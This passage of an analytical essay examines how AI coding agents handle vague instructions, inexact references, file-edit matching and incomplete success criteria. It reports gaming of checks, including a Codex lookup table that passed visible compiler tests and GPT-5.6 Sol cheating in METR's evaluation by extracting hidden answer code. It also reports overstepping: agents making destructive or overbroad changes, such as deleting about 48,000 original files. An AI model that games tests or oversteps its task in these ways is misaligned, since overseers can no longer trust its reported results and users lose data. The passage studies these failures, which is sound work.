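Unlike the gate study, which varied the objects around the request, Ji and colleagues' benchmark, UnderSpecBench, keeps the environment the same and varies the wording. It has 69 families of tasks in software development and operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For example, the tasks that destroy data draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

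Ji and colleagues wrote a fully explicit instruction for each family, then replaced parts of it to make it less clear in three respects. Intent had four levels, from a fully specified action to wording with little context and hints of a production system. Target certainty also had four levels, from a unique name to phrases such as "the stale config". Reach had two levels, a contained setting and a shared or production one where a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible. This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Each run took place in an isolated container, with real tools such as Git where possible and imitations of heavier services. A program, not a language model, scored each run against lists of the objects the agent should change and those it should leave alone.

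Ji and colleagues switched confirmation off, so nobody reviewed the agents' commands. The table shows how often each pairing of harness and model acted, crossed a boundary or asked a question. Crossing a boundary means changing the wrong object or doing something broader or more destructive than the task needed.

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs that acted | Asked |
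|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports boundary violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but its results show that this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all scored runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Both ranges also depend on the mix of prompts, three quarters of which don't identify the target uniquely, so they don't estimate how often agents go wrong on the instructions people usually write.

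The comparison between clear and unclear wording is more informative. These figures pool the five pairings and include only runs in which the agent acted. An agent could both change the wrong object and go too far, so the last two columns overlap.

| What changed in the instruction | Right action, nothing more | Wrong object | Broader than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: unique name → least certain | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
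| Intent: fully specified → least clear | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach: contained → shared or production | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An unclear target was by far the most harmful. Agents were somewhat more cautious when the target was least certain, acting in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% when it had a unique name. But so many of their actions were wrong that the share of all runs crossing a boundary rose from about 23% to 54%. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it. Vague intent was easier to overcome, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

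Even when the target had a unique name, about a third of actions crossed a boundary, mostly because they were too broad. Some of these instructions left the action vague, so the figure doesn't show how often actions cross a boundary when the whole instruction is explicit.

Agents barely reacted to the potential damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Under the threshold rule, higher stakes should have made them much more cautious. However, the test used only two levels of reach and changed only the wording, so an agent that inspected the environment may have found little sign of greater danger. Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not when the instruction implied more damage. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something definite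 to ask about, because it can see the candidates, while danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact.

How often agents went beyond the task's scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on the seven kinds of system where the right action changes a single contained object. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure. In those tasks, the agent often has to edit a shared mechanism, such as routing rules, and a change meant for one service can affect others.

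None of the models Ji and colleagues used was among the strongest of 2026. In WorkBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74.8% of tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 16.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may or may not be the version they used, completed 84.2% and caused harmful side effects in 12.8%. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused them in 1.9%. Styles and Miller didn't test Codex-5.1-mini. They report that leading models no longer update the wrong calendar event, a common error in 2024. However, the benchmark has been public since 2024, so some models may have seen the tasks in training.

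Stronger models would therefore probably do better on UnderSpecBench, but WorkBench can't show by how much, because most of its requests have a single right answer. Zhao and colleagues' results are more relevant. The newest models never acted when they could see that two records matched, but almost always acted when nothing in the search results indicated a second match.

### When the identifier leads somewhere else

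Even an exact identifier may not lead to the object the user and the agent have in mind. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. He told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, and the last involved replacing an old test copy of the project.

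TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy because the project's existing script couldn't refresh it in place. The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files, which the agent was right to delete. It also held 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 originals. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the project's local Git repository, and the developer had no proper remote backup.

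The agent had correctly identified the folder meant by "the old copy", and the user's limit was clear. But the script then wrongly treated everything it could reach through that folder as part of it. The script had a safeguard, though accounts of its flaw differ. TechRadar reports that it protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that it guarded against symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer from Windows junctions.

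All of this comes from the developer's own post, which he has since deleted and which TechRadar quotes from an archived copy. The exact numbers may therefore be wrong, but the mechanism is plausible, because deleting a folder's contents is dangerous whenever the program follows links out of the folder.

The same text can also refer to different objects in different programs. Docker, a software company, recounts a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named with a single tilde, then later tried to remove it with a command that left the tilde unquoted. The shell, the program that interprets such commands, treats an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the command targeted the home folder even though the agent had used the unwanted folder's exact name.

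Better wording from the user would have helped little in either case. Before deleting a folder and its contents, an agent can check where each path really leads and stop if any leads outside the intended folder. The user can also give the agent an account that can read the originals but not change or delete them, which protects them even if the agent's script follows a link.

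## When an approximate match is enough and when a reference must be exact

Agents often receive references that are slightly wrong. A user may mistype a server's name, or a model may leave out a space when quoting a line of code, so nothing in the system matches exactly. The agent can accept the most similar candidate (an approximate match) or refuse and report an error. Refusing wastes a step if that candidate was the right one, but accepting it can lead the agent to change the wrong object without anyone noticing.

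### How far apart the names are

Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, shows when the nearest candidate is sure to be right. Let $D(a,b)$ be the number of characters in which two strings differ, and suppose any two valid names differ in at least $d$ characters. Someone means the name $t$ but writes $w$, getting $e$ characters wrong. For any other valid name $n$,

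$$D(w,n) \ge D(t,n) - D(w,t) \ge d - e$$

The intended name is only $e$ characters away from what the person wrote, so it is nearer than every other name whenever $e < d - e$, or

$$e < \frac{d}{2}$$

The argument also covers missing and extra characters, provided $D$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

Two database servers called "prod-db-1" and "prod-db-7" share eight of the nine characters in their names. That makes the names 89% alike, but the shared characters don't help tell the servers apart. Here $d$ is 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one wrong character. If a user writes "prod-db-4" and no such server exists, the two real servers are equally close matches. If the user means server 1 and writes 7, the result is a valid name, and comparing spellings can't reveal the mistake.

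A 200-character passage of code is much easier to recognise. Suppose every other passage that a quotation might refer to differs from the right one by at least 60 characters. The nearest passage is then sure to be the right one, even if the quotation has up to 29 wrong characters. A quotation with two wrong spaces matches its source by 99% and any other passage by at most 71%. But length alone doesn't guarantee this. If the file contains the same passage twice, the distance $d$ between the copies is 0, and even a perfect quotation fits both.

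Stricter matching reduces the risk by an amount that depends on $d$. If an agent accepts only candidates within $r$ characters of the text, it can accept a wrong one only when the writer made at least $d - r$ mistakes. For the code passage, that takes 31 mistakes when $r$ is 29 and 58 when $r$ is 2. For the servers, one mistake is enough even when $r$ is 0. Requiring an exact name stops an agent from acting on "prod-db-4", but it doesn't help a user who remembers the wrong digit.

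Payment card numbers are a middle case. The last digit is calculated from the others so that changing any one digit makes the number invalid. This gives a $d$ of 2, which is enough to detect one wrong digit but not to correct it, so a shop's website asks the customer to check the number instead of guessing. Server names can have the same protection if people choose names that differ in many characters, such as "prod-db-orders" and "prod-db-billing".

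### A rule for accepting an approximate match

An agent usually doesn't know how many mistakes the writer made. It can, however, measure how similar the text is to the best candidate ($s_1$) and to the second best ($s_2$), on a scale from 0 to 1. A reasonable rule is to accept the best candidate only if

1. it is similar enough: $s_1 \ge \tau$
2. the second best is clearly worse: $s_1 - s_2 \ge \delta$
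3. the surroundings agree
4. the action can be undone

and otherwise to refuse.

The minimum similarity $\tau$ matters when the right object is missing. If a colleague has already deleted the branch that the user means, some other branch will still be the nearest match. The margin $\delta$ matters when there are near-duplicates. "Prod-db-4" scores a fairly high 0.89 against both servers, so the scores don't show which one the user means. A passage that occurs twice scores 1 both times, so the agent should refuse even though the quotation is exact.

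Surroundings are evidence from outside the reference, such as the lines above and below a passage, or the fact that one server holds the database the user has been discussing. Without them, an agent can't catch a wrong name that is also valid.

The fourth condition follows from the earlier threshold rule, under which an agent needs a higher probability of being right when a mistake would be worse. Suppose users are equally likely to mean either server, and write the other server's digit one time in 100. An agent that receives "prod-db-7" then has a 99% chance of acting on the right machine. That is high enough for reading a log file, but too low for the irreplaceable branch in the earlier example, where guessing made sense only above 99.75%. For an action that nobody can undo, an agent should reject approximate matches, and it may need a second piece of evidence even when a short name matches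 exactly.

### Edits to files that have changed

Code editing is a good test of this reasoning because agents do it constantly and a program can check where each edit went. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies what happens when a file changes between when an agent reads it and when its edit arrives. Althoubi constructed 640 edits to 224 real Python files and specified the correct final text of each file before applying any edits. In some trials, Althoubi then changed the indentation or added or removed lines above the target.

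Each of the 23,040 trials had one of three outcomes. In a success, the file ended up as intended. In a clean failure, the edit didn't take effect, so the agent would learn of the problem and could try again. In a silent failure, the edit changed the wrong place without raising an error.

The edits specified their location in four ways. Some quoted the code to replace, and Althoubi matched these quotations at three levels of strictness. Others used a unified diff, a standard format that includes a few unchanged lines around each change. The rest gave a range of line numbers or the name of a function to replace.

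| How the edit gave its location | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file disturbed | Silent failure, file disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, matched exactly | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in whitespace | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotation, fuzzy match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7%, in unchanged files |

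Line numbers fail for the same reason as the server names: a number that is off by one is usually still valid. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, lines 40 to 52 still exist, so an edit to those lines goes through and overwrites the wrong code. An exact quotation specifies what the lines should contain, so if the code has changed, the quotation no longer matches anything and the agent gets an error message.

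Referring to functions by name caused errors even in unchanged files, because a Python file can contain several functions with the same name, such as a "save" function in each of two classes.

The 99.1% counts only files that had shifted, so it doesn't estimate how often line-number edits go wrong in ordinary use. If one edit in 50 were made to a shifted file, line numbers would silently damage about 2% of edits. Function names would do more silent damage than line numbers unless about 13% of edits were made to shifted files. But agents also cause shifts themselves. If an agent makes five changes to a file and the first adds a line, every line number below that line is out of date.

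The paper overstates the safety of quotation when it says that search-and-replace edits, which quote the code to be replaced, never fail silently. Its own table shows that with fuzzy matching, 2.3% of edits in one place and 39.3% of edits in several places failed silently. Having more places to go wrong can't explain most of that increase. If an edit had two places and each independently failed at the single-place rate, only about 4.5% of edits would fail silently. Althoubi attributes the rise to shorter quotations. The minimum-distance argument predicts this effect, since short passages tend to differ from each other in fewer characters. Fuzzy matching also never rejected any of these edits, so every mistake was silent.

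### What refusing ambiguous matches adds

Exact and whitespace-tolerant quotation produced no silent failures in the main experiment, where the software refused quotations that matched more than one place. When Althoubi made it take the first match instead, silent failures rose to 2.0% with exact matching and 2.3% when ignoring whitespace. Quoting the text lets the software detect that two places fit, but it still has to check for a second match and stop if it finds one.

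Althoubi's proposed remedy, Robust-Apply, implements the first two conditions of the rule above. It rejects very short quotations, then looks for a unique match, first exactly and then ignoring whitespace. If it finds none, it accepts a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and the next-best match scores at least 0.20 lower. The 200-character passage with two wrong spaces would pass, because it scores 0.99 and the next-best match scores at most 0.71. "Prod-db-4" would miss both thresholds.

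Robust-Apply had one silent failure in 8,320 trials. It happened when GNU patch, the standard program for applying diffs, applied a change at a shifted location, so unified diffs can fail silently too. Silent failures stayed at or below 0.05% with minimum similarities from 0.85 to 0.95 and margins from 0.10 to 0.30, so the exact thresholds didn't matter much.

Robust-Apply completed only 51% of single-place edits to disturbed files, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching. Per 100 such edits, it refused about 49 to avoid 2.3 silent failures, or about 21 refusals for each failure avoided. If the agent can re-read the file and quote it afresh in six seconds, avoiding one silent failure takes about two minutes, which is worthwhile for almost any file. If a person has to spend five minutes on each refusal, it takes nearly two hours, and relying on tests to catch the mistakes might take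 less time. Re-reading should usually work, because exact quotation succeeded every time in unchanged files.

These rates come from artificial changes to Python files on one Linux machine. Althoubi examined only nine edits written by a model, so the experiment shows how each kind of reference fails but not how often agents produce bad references.

### Repeated text and line numbers that are slightly off

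Even in a file that hasn't changed, identifying text by quoting it can fail if the text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) compared edit formats on 97 edits to prose, Python and JavaScript. A program wrote the correct edit in each format, so a model's mistakes couldn't affect the result. Search-and-replace produced the wrong document in 11 cases, including six of the 31 prose edits. In all 11, the quoted text occurred more than once and the software changed the first occurrence. Unified diffs and Liu's own format produced the right document in all 97 cases. In Liu's format, a model writes the new text and copies the rest by giving ranges of line numbers.

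Line numbers did better than quotations here because they were correct and the files hadn't changed. When Liu randomly moved the ends of the copied ranges by up to one line, the share of documents that came out right fell from 100% to 15.48%. Liu's format therefore needs exact line numbers, whereas quoting more text or using software that didn't guess would have fixed the 11 failed quotations.

Models also have trouble producing line numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write edits in several formats. With formats that relied on line numbers, it solved between 14.1% and 37.7% of programming problems on the first attempt, averaged over five benchmarks. The higher figure came from a version that printed the line numbers beside the code. Newer and larger models may be better at this.

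With quotations, the same model solved 45.7% when it quoted the shortest passage that was unique in the file and 54.4% when it always included at least three lines of context. Cheng and colleagues found the shortest unique passage by adding one line above and one below until only one place matched. They say the extra context made the quotation more robust. The shortest unique quotation may differ from some other passage by a single character, so one wrong character could make it match the wrong place. A user or an agent quoting a passage should therefore include a little more than uniqueness requires.

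A unified diff normally gives both a line number and the surrounding text. The line number distinguishes between repeated passages, and the text shows when the number is out of date. People can write references the same way. For example, "the retry limit in `fetch_orders`, around line 40, currently set to 3" gives an agent three facts to compare. The agent should stop if they point to different places.

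### How working agents match text

Some coding agents accept much looser matches than Robust-Apply does. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that programmers run from the command line. When the model quotes some code to replace, OpenDev tries nine kinds of match in order and uses the first that succeeds:

1. an exact match
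2. a match that ignores spaces at the ends of lines
3. the same first and last lines, with a similarity of at least 0.3 for the text between them if there are several candidates
4. a match that treats any run of whitespace as one space
5. a match that ignores indentation and blank lines
6. a match after converting codes such as `\n` into the characters they stand for
7. a match after trimming the ends of the quotation, extended to whole lines if necessary
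8. the same first and last non-empty lines, with a similarity of at least 0.5 for the region
9. a line-by-line match, ignoring spaces at the ends, across all occurrences

An earlier version, which tried only an exact match and one that ignored surrounding whitespace, was the largest source of "content not found" errors. Models often rebuild code from memory instead of copying it, so they get small formatting details wrong. Bui says the longer chain resolved the vast majority of these failures, but some of the edits that now apply may have landed in the wrong place.

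The third step looks risky because many blocks of code begin and end with the same lines, and a similarity of 0.3 allows most of the text between them to differ. The step also runs before the safer fourth and fifth steps, so OpenDev could accept a loose match where a stricter one would have found the right passage.

OpenDev has other checks that reduce the danger. It refuses an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, which prevents most of the disturbances in Althoubi's experiment. It also refuses a match that isn't unique, saves the earlier version so that the user can undo the change, and reports any programming errors that appear after the edit. But requiring a unique match is a weaker check than requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by a margin. A wrong edit that is still valid code can also pass unnoticed, in which case nobody will know to undo it.

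Developers of other harnesses disagree about how strict matching should be. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. Claude Code and Mistral Vibe require an exact quotation that occurs only once. OpenCode and Hermes each use a chain of nine increasingly loose matching steps, while Pi corrects for differences in whitespace and character encoding but has no similarity threshold. A comment in Hermes's code says that its chain was inspired by OpenCode's, and OpenCode credits Cline and Gemini CLI for its own, so the popularity of long chains isn't independent evidence that they work.

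Barbaste and colleagues cite Mistral Vibe's recent move to exact matching as evidence that stronger models make strict rules more practical. That may be true, but their footnote weakens the example. Mistral Vibe's older version used fuzzy matching only to suggest the closest passage in error messages, never to apply an edit.

That older design seems a good compromise. The software uses similarity to find the passage that the agent probably meant, and the agent must then quote it exactly before anything changes. A refusal is also more useful if it includes instructions for recovering. *AT-AT* (2026) presents a method that improves tool descriptions using records of agents' runs. The method revised OpenCode's description of its editing tool, which already included a warning that an edit fails if the quoted text is missing or matches several places. The new version adds an instruction to re-read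 the file and copy the exact text, including spaces and line endings.

### Checking a command before it runs

Shell commands also contain references, because each command names a program and its options. Althoubi tested a checker that uses the shell's parser to check the syntax, confirms that the program exists, and looks up each option in the program's help text. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth of the commands were valid, and the rest were deliberately broken in one of four ways.

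The checker caught 95.8% of the broken commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the option check, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters, cut false alarms to 7.0%. This change could not have caused more missed errors, because none of the broken commands contained an error of that kind.

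The syntax and program checks raised no false alarms and caught half the broken commands, because only half had one of those two faults. Althoubi recommends blocking commands that fail either check but only warning about suspicious options. This matches how reliable the checks are, because the shell's parser determines what syntax is valid, whereas help text is an incomplete list of options. The checks take about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the checker has read the help text.

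Checking that a command has correct syntax and names a real program can establish only that the command is valid. One command with an unquoted tilde targeted a user's home folder, and it would have passed because it met both conditions.

### People, accounts and records

Althoubi suggests extending such checks to other actions. An agent could confirm that a file path exists, check a request to an online service against the service's published format, or test a database change against the database's rules. Althoubi didn't test any of these, and the success and failure rates for code edits shouldn't be applied to customer records.

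The minimum-distance argument also applies to records, and it suggests that they are harder to match. Names are short, many people share them, and similar spelling is a poor guide to identity. "Maria Gonzalez" and "Mario Gonzalez" are 93% alike but are different people, while "Bob" and "Robert" look different but may be the same person. If two customers are both called Sophia Silva, $d$ is 0, and even a perfectly spelled name doesn't identify which one is meant.

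Many systems assign record numbers in sequence, so a single wrong digit usually produces another customer's number, which a format check will accept. Long random identifiers are much safer, because a mistake will almost certainly produce one that doesn't exist, and the agent will get an error.

Records are riskier than code for two other reasons. An agent editing a file can search the whole file for a second match, whereas a customer search may return only the first of several matches. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can reliably recall an email, and a cancelled flight may have sold out by the time anyone notices the mistake.

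Records contain plenty of other details to check a reference against. "Cancel reservation 48213 for Sophia Silva on 14 May" gives a number that identifies one booking and two facts that should match it. Suppose one number in 200 is wrong, and one in 1,000 of those wrong numbers belongs to a booking with the same name and date. An agent that checks the name and date would then cancel the wrong booking once in 200,000 requests instead of once in 200. This works only if the name and date come from the user, because three details copied from the same wrong search result will always agree with each other.

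## Success criteria that say too little or too much

An agent that has found the right booking, file or server still needs to know when it has finished. A success criterion is a stated condition or test for accepting the result, such as "all the tests pass". Tests can also help users confirm what they meant, but an agent mostly treats them as a target. It keeps changing its work until the test passes, which favours the easiest way to pass. The agent isn't penalised for neglecting a quality the criterion omits, and may sacrifice that quality to improve one the criterion includes.

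### What happens to omitted qualities

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled how bad the results can get when a success criterion is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, whose levels are $s$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each attribute. A robot maximises a proxy, a score that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. People leave out attributes because they are hard to list or measure, as with the incomplete contracts that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss. The limit on what is possible is $C(s) \le 0$. Because $C$ also increases with every attribute, more of one attribute means less of another once the world reaches that limit.

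Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have stopped there.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the attributes can't be negative and start at the values in the first row below.

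| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 10 | 19.83 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked partway would have concluded that the proxy was working.

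The floor at zero limits the damage here. Suppose instead that two attributes, $x$ and $y$, start at 0 and can become very negative. Utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 2$, and the proxy counts only $x$. However far $y$ falls, $x$ stays below 1. At $y = -10$, $x$ is 0.9993 and utility is about −9. Lowering $y$ to −20 would raise $x$ by less than a thousandth and reduce utility by about another 10, but a robot maximising $x$ would still lower $y$.

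The second theorem generalises this. If two conditions hold, a robot optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any chosen level, whatever method it uses. First, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the states that are both possible and better than any given level must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

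Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, one of which is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes. With diversity held at 4 and well-being at 8, the robot would balance revenue and engagement at about 3.16 each, and utility would rise from 18 to 18.32. The gain is small, but every increase in the proxy now also increases utility. The difficulty is identifying and protecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

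The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough alone, because a robot could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the first revision. It works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the proxy, and if the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, which has a utility of 20 in this example. A user can approximate both by telling an agent to change only what the task requires, enforcing this with permissions, and reviewing the work in stages.

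A proxy can also mention every attribute and still fail. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examined other conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, addressed his objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies with missing attributes. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches that together have four settings. It values three of the settings as people do but rates the fourth, in which two trains collide, highest, so it will choose the collision if it maximises its score. The example shows that such a proxy can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

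### Why short tasks are safer

A short, bounded task doesn't meet several of these assumptions. The robot pushes its proxy as high as possible, but an agent that has to make a page load in under two seconds can stop at 1.9, and it may get there without sacrificing anything. If the page is slow because the code fetches the same data twice, removing the second fetch speeds it up without making anything else worse.

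Backups and permissions also limit how much worse the qualities omitted from the criterion can get, and the user can review the result and ask for changes. A language model can also rely on its defaults in addition to the criterion.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the related result that some proxy will improve on the current state, no matter how little information it contains about people's aims, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This favours a threshold such as "under two seconds" over "as fast as possible", which would keep the agent searching after it had run out of harmless improvements.

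Short tasks can still shortchange omitted qualities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities and partly shares the user's aims. Let $w_i$ be how much the user values quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the weights were

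$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the user values two qualities equally, the evaluation measures only one of them, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, although an even split would be best for the user. Compared with an even split, the sum of the two qualities is only 5% lower, but the unmeasured quality is 37% lower.

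### Passing the tests and missing the purpose

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents neglect requirements that their tests don't cover. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the features in ways the specification required. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so a gap between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

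Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores exceeded its hidden scores by about 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three methods for choosing which attempts to develop further. This gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

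In the most extreme case, which involved a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

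Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. The paper calls the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which seems too strong. The hidden tests are harder, so an agent that tried honestly but wasn't good enough would also have a gap. Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

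Gaming can also prevent anyone from measuring what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR had tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

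METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as expected. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

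| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats, METR can't tell from the run whether it could have done the work honestly, so scoring the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the 11.3 hours partly reflects how METR wrote the instructions.

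### Tests that reject correct work

The opposite fault is a test that requires something that isn't in the specification. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a problem reported in an open-source Python project, then checks the model's code with hidden tests from the project's own fix. The developers wrote those tests for one solution, so the tests may reject others that work equally well. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review the problems and selected 500 that seemed sound to form SWE-bench Verified.

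OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

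In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

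OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct solution, an agent whose work was right 90% of the time would score about 75%.

Unfair tests can also favor a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

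OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

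Many tests were too strict, or enforced requirements that the prompt omitted or contradicted, which lowers scores. Others checked too little, so incomplete work could pass and raise scores. The engineers chose checking too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%.

Subtracting the broken tasks from a model's failures would therefore give the wrong score on SWE-bench Pro. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but only 531 remain after removing the 200 that the agents' review rejected, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from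 the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmarks for its models' failures, but its published examples are easy to check, and the memorised answers make its own scores less credible.

### Three criteria for a faster page

Suppose a company's sales report page takes six seconds to load, and someone asks an agent to "make the report page load faster".

The criterion "the timing script must report an average below two seconds" is too loose. If the script opens the same report ten times, the agent could meet the criterion by saving a copy of the page after the first request and reusing it for the other nine. If the first load takes six seconds and the others take 0.1 seconds each, the average is 0.69 seconds. But anyone opening a different report still waits six seconds, and anyone reopening this one may see old figures. If the agent's code reuses the copy without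 checking who is logged in, one manager might see another's report.

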